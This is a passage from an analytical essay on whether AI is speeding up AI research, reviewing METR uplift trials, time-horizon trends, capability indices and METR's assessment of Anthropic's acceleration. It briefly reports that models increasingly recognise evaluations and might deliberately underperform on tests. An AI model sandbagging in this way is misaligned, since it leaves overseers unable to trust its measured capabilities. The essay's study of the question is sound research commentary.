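Naam combines several of these frictions in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects very rapid AI progress, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. This suggests a smaller shortfall than Naam estimates, though he calls his calibration tentative.

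Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where AI use per researcher, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose 1.6-fold. If AI use alone caused the increase, each doubling of AI use led to about 7% more experiments. But a company short of chips can't run many more experiments, however good its AI is. AI may still be helping it choose better ones, which wouldn't show up in the number of experiments. The figures are therefore better evidence that compute is scarce than that AI contributes little.

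He also points out that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. This supports the case that hard tasks matter, and it fits Narayanan's expectation. But the evidence covers only the stage when people still do essential work, and by Amdahl's law most of the speed-up comes when the last of that work disappears. Naam replies, correctly, that even fully autonomous AI would face diminishing returns, but Ho and Whitfill's central estimates suggest that labour could grow fast enough to overcome them.

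In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's November report on Anthropic is evidence against this. It estimates a pace about twice the historical rate and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also summarises, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. If so, Anthropic may be speeding up partly by spending more, which is easier for a company to sustain for a year than for a decade.

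### Which friction matters most within a year

Diminishing returns mainly determine how long an acceleration lasts, since progress can speed up greatly for a year even if r is below 1. A shortage of data would mostly affect subjects outside AI research.

Hard-to-automate tasks would probably matter most early in the year, while people still do a substantial share of the research. If AI takes over those tasks, the company has plenty of labour, and the main limit becomes compute for experiments. New data centres would not be ready in time, but the company could move chips from other uses. If it used three times as much compute for training as for research, cancelling all training would quadruple the compute for experiments, but only once, and would leave the company without a new model. Moving chips used to serve customers would help more but reduce revenue. The length of training runs is also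 partly a compute problem, because a shorter run on the same chips uses less compute.

Compute for experiments is the constraint most likely to determine whether progress in the final year becomes twice as fast or thirty times as fast. The best study of this constraint produced two opposite results. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but a company working at twice its old pace might not yet notice a bottleneck that would limit it to ten times the old pace.

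## Experiments and public capability trends

Outsiders can measure some of this without seeing a company's records, by running controlled experiments on how much AI helps with research and engineering and by tracking how released models perform on fixed tests. An experiment can establish that AI caused a speed-up, though usually for only a few people on a few tasks. Trends in test results can cover dozens of models over several years, but they don't establish the cause.

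### Developers with and without AI

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known experiment, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

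The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, but the misjudgement still matters because many estimates of labour uplift come from asking engineers. Todd cites the misjudgement as a reason to doubt the large gains that Anthropic's researchers report.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the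 pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on other things while their AI agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI improves. In the final year before an intelligence explosion, few good engineers might agree to work without AI, and those who did would not be typical.

One way around this is to compare a new model with an older one. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

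That is a large gain from one model to another, but it comes from a single task on which success is easy to measure. It also isn't an estimate of total uplift, because the pilot contains no evidence about how much faster people work with Opus 4.6 than alone. If Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed, for example, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone.

### AI and human researchers compared

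Other experiments give AI systems and people the same research problem. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with weak-to-strong supervision, an AI safety problem in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Each training method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could do with correct labels. The AI agents' methods closed 97% of the gap, and the human researchers' methods closed 23%.

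This is a real research problem, and the margin is very large. But AI agents are very well suited to tasks with a numerical score, since they can try many variations and keep whatever raises it. The result doesn't mean the agents were four times as good at research, and a method that closes nearly all of the gap in one set-up may do much less in another.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) bears more directly on what limits the feedback loop. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separates research taste from coding speed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 experts. This is a harder comparison than one with any single expert, because different experts could have made the best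 attempt on different tasks.

If compute for experiments is the main bottleneck, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is roughly like having 2.3 times as many chips for them. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts around June 2026, and its advantage would be about 37-fold by October 2027. However, less than a year of data on eight tasks is weak evidence for such a forecast. A company's researchers also already use AI to plan their experiments, so replacing them would help the company less than a comparison with unaided experts suggests.

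Efficiency can only be compared where results have a score, and AI does worse where people have to judge the quality of the work. Anthropic built a separate test called TASTE, in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5's best score was 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on a test with only 92 pairs.

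*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, also covers work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR's rating for this work rose in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. It isn't obvious how a design can clear the bar without being useful.

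So AI may already be better than top experts at picking the next experiment when the goal is fixed, but worse at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. How the final year goes depends a lot on how much of AI research consists of choosing goals, and these experiments don't measure that share.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The most widely cited trend is in time horizons, the measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

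chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of around 0.6. The formula then gives an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, not that it has even odds on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code well would often be much faster.

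The fitted curve can give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. Careless failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

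### From seven months to less than four

Between 2019 and 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Progress then sped up. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt already put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024 it was 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

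Some of that comes from the new tasks. The old ones gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, so replacing part of the test changed the result by about a fifth. Other choices matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, for example, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would not change.

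A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of the same 228 tasks, found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes in 2023, so the models that followed it had the easier range to cover first. Horizons have since grown faster beyond 30 minutes, where progress is harder, which suggests that the underlying acceleration is larger than the doubling times imply.

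The faster growth could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes it to reinforcement learning. Companies started with small amounts of reinforcement learning and could scale it up very quickly, but once it takes up a large share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. The essay predicted a return towards the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

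The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's update includes much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives its main results as reported by The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The essay's prediction could still come true in 2027, but the fast trend has lasted longer than a brief catch-up would explain.

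### One year of extrapolation

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every 105 days, it would double about 3.5 times in a year, an increase of about 11 times. By March 2027 it would be about 180 hours, roughly a working month.

Neither the 16-hour figure nor the doubling time is that precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, around an estimate of 12. If the 16-hour figure is proportionally as uncertain, the true value could be anywhere from 7 to 88 hours. The doubling time could be as long as 161 days, the top of METR's interval for models since 2023, or as short as the 89 days it found for models since 2024.

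| Horizon in March 2026 | A year later, doubling every 161 days | Every 105 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 34 hours | 79 hours | 120 hours |
| 16 hours | 77 hours | 180 hours | 270 hours |
| 88 hours | 420 hours | 980 hours | 1,500 hours |

The forecast of a month is therefore consistent with a horizon of anywhere from about a week to most of a working year. The corners of the table are less likely than the middle, because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. But even with the doubling time fixed at 105 days, the longest possible horizon is 12 times the shortest.

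The later measurement allows a rough check of the projection. On the central assumptions, the time horizon would have passed 50 hours by mid-September, so a horizon of one working week in the autumn is slightly shorter than projected. A gap this small means little because METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

It is also hard to know how much a 180-hour horizon would help a company. METR (2026) had its researchers act out a working day with imaginary AI systems whose horizon was about 200 hours. The organisers assumed that the systems would succeed 80% of the time on clearly defined tasks that take a person 40 hours, but would write only as well as a new employee. They were guessing how uneven the systems' abilities would be, and that unevenness determines how much work people would still have to do.

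### The public index and falling prices

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four public measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to the earlier part of each record and checked which best predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

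This points to a likely cause of the acceleration other than AI doing AI research. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI was much less useful to researchers than it is now. A single change of method would bend the curve once, while a strengthening feedback loop would keep bending it. However, several curves that bend continuously also fit the data well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate or rule out a gradual steepening.

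The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained their models for. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change could have gone undetected.

Todd reported that in spring 2026, outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the public index's existing trend, while Anthropic's internal version of the index put it well ahead. His best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding by AI agents and the public one more to difficult mathematics. He thought that agents' coding mattered more for a feedback loop. But he also thought that Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, which would bring progress forward without making it permanently faster.

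Falling prices are another public sign of progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold drop is equivalent to at least 80-fold a year, so the rate varies widely between tests.

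Cheaper AI lets a company run more automated researchers, which is an assumption of the growth models. But the price to customers depends on competition, profit margins and the price of chips as well as the company's own costs. Small models can also do well on an old test without being able to do research. Falling prices are therefore good evidence that last year's abilities are getting cheaper, but much weaker evidence about how fast the best models are improving.

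### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI were greatly speeding up research, discoveries should come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an acceleration in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms up to August 2026.

The change is clearest in security. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. For the browser Firefox, the count rose from 210 to 342. The raw counts exaggerate the change, because severe flaws increased less than minor ones, and flaws that attackers exploited increased much less. People have also spent a great deal of money looking for vulnerabilities with AI, and more searching finds more flaws even if the tools have not improved.

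In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but paper counts are a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers don't contain more results than before, and that authors have become more productive mostly by joining larger teams. METR therefore also counted solutions to problems on well-known lists of open problems, and found that people had solved three of these problems with AI in 2026.

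Those figures are already out of date. In August, METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open, but AI has since solved at least two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to call the acceleration in mathematics in late 2026 modest.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for a software intelligence explosion. It examined seven long-running records, including the speed of a standard program for business planning problems and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which still gains about 50 rating points a year. The closest to AI research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI systems had made five credited contributions to it, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In another contest, to train an image classifier,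 an AI system cut the record by about 23%, which is not unusual in that contest's history.

METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because researchers had reported impressive results from using AI to optimise algorithms. One possible explanation is that AI finds the easy improvements and then runs out of them, which Cunningham and Shetty compare to picking apples from a tree. Another is that companies may keep their results secret. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to disclose it, whereas a security researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it. OpenAI did announce that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently, but companies choose which of these results to announce.

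METR's finding is therefore decent evidence that AI was not yet transforming algorithm research everywhere by August, but poor evidence about the few companies where an intelligence explosion would start.

### What public data can miss

The first difficulty is running out of hard tasks. METR's test suite in early 2026 had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them; the other times were estimates. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If horizons keep doubling every 105 days, adding tasks ten times as long would extend the test's useful life by less than a year. Timing people on month-long tasks also takes at least a month.

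Wide intervals delay the detection of any change. If the pace of progress suddenly doubled, horizons would double every 52 days instead of every 105. After three months, the horizon would be 1.8 times as long as on the old trend, which is within the usual error of a single reading. After six months, halfway through the final year, it would be 3.3 times as long, and people would probably notice. Comparing models on the same tasks would reveal the change somewhat sooner, because part of the error cancels out.

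Public tests also favour tasks with clear answers, since a computer can score them easily. Companies train their models on such tasks for the same reason. METR's *Notes* include a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Test scores can therefore overstate how useful AI is to researchers. They could also understate a later acceleration, if AI became much better at judgement when its coding scores were already near the maximum.

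Tests may not always reveal everything a model can do. METR also found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often because something about the situation looks fake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says capable models might deliberately do worse on some tests. There is little sign that this has distorted the time horizon trend so far.

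Unreleased models leave a bigger gap. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and the evaluation usually takes at least another one to two weeks. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, then on the current trend its internal horizon is about 3.3 times as long as the public one. If progress inside the company is twice as fast, its internal horizon is 11 times as long.

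Even a released model may differ from the version that the company's own researchers use. Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, including building the systems that train them. At first, it did not tell users when the restriction applied. The restriction may be a sensible precaution, but outsiders who test how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research could be testing a weakened version.

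Outsiders can sometimes see the internal evidence but can't always publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

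## Measurements from inside AI companies

A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined the company's records. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. Public tests show little of what happens inside a company. METR's estimate is the best available measurement of the pace of progress at a leading AI company, and much of the argument about the final year now relies on it.

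### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. (At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made about five months of progress while they were there.)

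The scores included those of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees an especially useful record. These dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own test results.

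Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but the redactions cover most of the key evidence behind them, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and some of the company's forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a competitor would value knowing which methods had worked, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusions. Even with the evidence, outsiders might not agree, because METR thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

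### Estimating a change of slope

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The simplest way to estimate a change like this is to fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

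Here t is time, T is the date of the change, b is the old slope, and c is the slope added after T. The acceleration is (b + c)/b. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15 points a year. After one year, a model on the new line scores about 14 points more than one on the old line.

A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, so statisticians add the bend only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. When Epoch AI analysed public trends, for example, one of its methods added a bend only if the fit improved by more than a set penalty.

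The recent slope is the less reliable part of METR's ratio because it depends on a single year of models. If the slope depended only on the first and last scores of that year, and the last score were four points too high, the true slope would be 25 points a year instead of 29, and the acceleration would be about 1.6.

METR's interval allows for errors of this kind but not for the effects of other choices in the analysis. A capabilities index has no natural unit, so whoever builds it has to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Other assumptions about this distribution give estimates from 1.1, which would be a very small acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on more of the benchmarks, which makes the newest models harder to compare.

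METR's overall judgement of "about twice" therefore relies partly on evidence that readers can't see, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97, which has since become public, from a leading indicator in the private version of the same document. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

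### A bend, a jump or a late arrival

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, instead of two trend lines that meet. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. This pattern fits Todd's suggestion that Mythos Preview is an unusually large model.

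The unreleased models make it harder to explain everything by a jump alone. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a mixture of a jump and faster progress is still possible, since a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well on dprkay's redrawn graph.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but doubts that AI caused it. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by a similar amount. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

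This is a serious objection, and METR accepts part of it. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI has since become the main cause. If so, the effect of those other factors must have faded about as quickly as the effect of AI grew, because the line after October 2025 is roughly straight. That could have happened, but such a coincidence needs evidence, and the public has seen very little of the evidence METR relied on. More data should help distinguish the two explanations. If reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic, the slope should stay where it is or fall back, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep making it steeper.

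### Why training compute isn't the explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) also stresses this finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It is easier to establish than most of the others. Training compute grows every year, but the earlier trend already includes its usual growth, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than usual.

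Suppose that compute and software each contributed half of the earlier progress, and that training compute tripled every year. To double the overall pace of progress while software's contribution stayed the same, compute's contribution would have to triple. Training compute would then have to grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold. METR had the company's data on training compute, and a change of that size would be obvious in it.

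Companies also use compute for experiments, however, and this argument doesn't cover that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly try more ideas has a strong reason to buy or reassign chips to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

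If AI doubles a company's effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, software progress becomes twice as fast, with labour contributing 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%.

### How much of it is due to AI

Little public evidence supports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reported by the Associated Press that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

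Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause were redacted. She works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and didn't see the full version. For now, the 80% is the opinion of careful people who have seen better evidence than anyone else outside the company, so it has some value but shouldn't be used in a calculation as if it were a measurement.

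Tadepalli's formula would cut the figure almost in half. He divides METR's 80% in the same proportions, giving 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for everything else. A machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits Tadepalli's argument.

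He assumes that Anthropic could get more research compute at a constant price, but it would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training runs and customers. If chips got more expensive quickly enough, the company would have added fewer of them and AI's share would be larger. For that share to return to 80%, the cost of each additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold every time research compute doubled. That seems steep, though a chip shortage can raise costs steeply. The simplest way to resolve this would be to look at how Anthropic's research compute grew each month.

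If the company bought more chips because of AI, then AI can fairly be credited with or blamed for that part of the acceleration too. But this doesn't help much in predicting the next year, because the company can't copy chips the way it copies its AI, and the number of chips limits how many copies it can run.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra infers from METR's result that Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, and gives three reasons.

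Capability has two inputs, software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide the entire acceleration. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from software. To double the overall pace of progress, software has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before, which is three times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

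Labour, in turn, is only one of two inputs to software, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

speed of software progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, labour must be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up. Doubling the pace of software progress therefore requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

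Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work than it would have on the old schedule. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the uplift is now perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. This is a larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

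### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from a 2.5-fold software speed-up, the middle of Cotra's range, and changes one assumption at a time. It does not account for easy ideas running out.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Software 2.5 times as fast, labour and compute equally important | 6.3 |
| Software only twice as fast | 4 |
| Software three times as fast | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third instead of one-half | 16 |
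| Labour replaces compute easily (elasticity of 2.58) | 4.5 |
| Labour replaces compute poorly (elasticity of 0.67) | 14 |
| Labour replaces compute very poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | No amount is enough |
| Experiment compute also rises to 2.5 times its old trend | 2.5 |

The factor in the table that matters most is how easily labour can replace compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's study of AI companies estimated this elasticity at both 2.58 and about zero, so the evidence doesn't rule out a high or a low value. At an elasticity of 0.5, more labour can at most double the pace, and Anthropic would already be past that limit. If METR's figures are right, either labour replaces compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic greatly increased its compute for experiments.

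The last row shows why Tadepalli's objection matters. If Anthropic expanded its experiments in proportion to its researchers' speed, the researchers would only have to work 2.5 times as fast, and Cotra's squaring step would not apply.

The effect of ideas getting harder to find depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose software normally triples in quality each year, and that the returns to research effort, r, are 1. Three months at 2.5 times the old pace would put software about 1.5 times ahead of where it would have been. Research would then need 1.5 times the combined inputs to keep up the pace, or 2.3 times the labour if the whole increase came from labour. The required uplift would rise from 6.3 to about 14 after three months, and to over 30 after six.

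If AI had been responsible for the acceleration since October 2025, the same calculation would require an uplift of about 170, which nobody at Anthropic reports. So either AI became the main cause only recently, as METR believes, or some of the assumptions understate how much labour contributes to progress. Cotra's figure of ten is reasonable as a rough guess, but anything from 2.5 to 30 is compatible with what METR published.

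### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra also argues that the speed-up could very quickly lead to further speed-ups. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and if she is right, the final year before the singularity may already have begun.

Her own third step makes the extrapolation harder to sustain. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labour uplift would have to grow about 27-fold over a year to keep software improving at 2.5 times the old pace throughout that year. It would have to grow about 11-fold if r is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues estimate. For progress to accelerate further, uplift would have to grow even faster, or the company would need more chips.

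Better AI could raise labour uplift 11-fold in a year if it took over most of the tasks that people still do, because, by Amdahl's law, automating the last tasks brings the largest gains. But a doubled pace by itself doesn't imply a quadrupled pace a year later. The naive extrapolation requires AI to improve research labour more than tenfold a year, which METR's slope doesn't measure.

### The companies' own figures

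Anthropic has published more direct figures on how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced three measures, including the share of AI R&D that AI leads. Claude led about 1% of this work in March 2026, with people supervising it only at a high level, and 26% by August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure.

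The share rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and so short a record is consistent with each of the following projections. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass half in January 2027 and approach 100% late that year. If it kept doubling about once a month, it would have passed half in September 2026. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

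The share is also hard to reconcile with employees' estimates of their own speed. If people no longer spent any time on 26% of their old work, they would do the rest only about 1.35 times as fast. Yet in informal Slack polls in October, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Either most of that gain, if it is real, comes from tasks on which people still direct the AI closely, or the polls and the share cover different work. They could differ because an AI that costs little to run can be set to do research that nobody would have done before.

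The figures on code have similar problems. Salvaggio notes that in May Anthropic credited Claude with 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared software. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If both figures counted the same code, the 20% that Claude didn't write would be 1.6 times the total an engineer merged per day in 2024. It would be odd for engineers to write more by hand now than before they had good AI tools, so the two figures probably count different things.

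Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated what the figure would imply for research if the extra code were as good as the old. Every economic model he tried implied a more than twofold uplift for researchers from coding agents alone. That is a useful lower figure to compare with Cotra's tenfold one, but it depends on the assumption about code quality that Anthropic doubts.

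OpenAI's figures, which Naam used in his case against a fast takeoff, vary even more widely, because AI use per researcher grew far more than experiments did. The closer a figure is to finished research, the smaller it tends to be, so outsiders should heavily discount statistics about tokens or lines of code. The large figures can still be accurate, since in Cotra's model a tenfold rise in labour goes with a twofold rise in the pace of progress.

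Both companies have also begun to publish their pretraining loss, a more direct measure of the models themselves. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI released its loss over time in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Measuring loss doesn't require anyone to choose exam questions, and loss has no 100% ceiling near which good models' scores bunch up.

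But the pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. This limits it as a measure of overall progress but makes it useful in the dispute with nostalgebraist. If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from more reinforcement learning, the AECI curve would bend in late 2025 and the loss curve would not. If AI were speeding up all of the company's research, both curves should bend, though the loss curve might bend later because new pretraining methods wouldn't affect it until the next large run.

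### What AI still can't do alone

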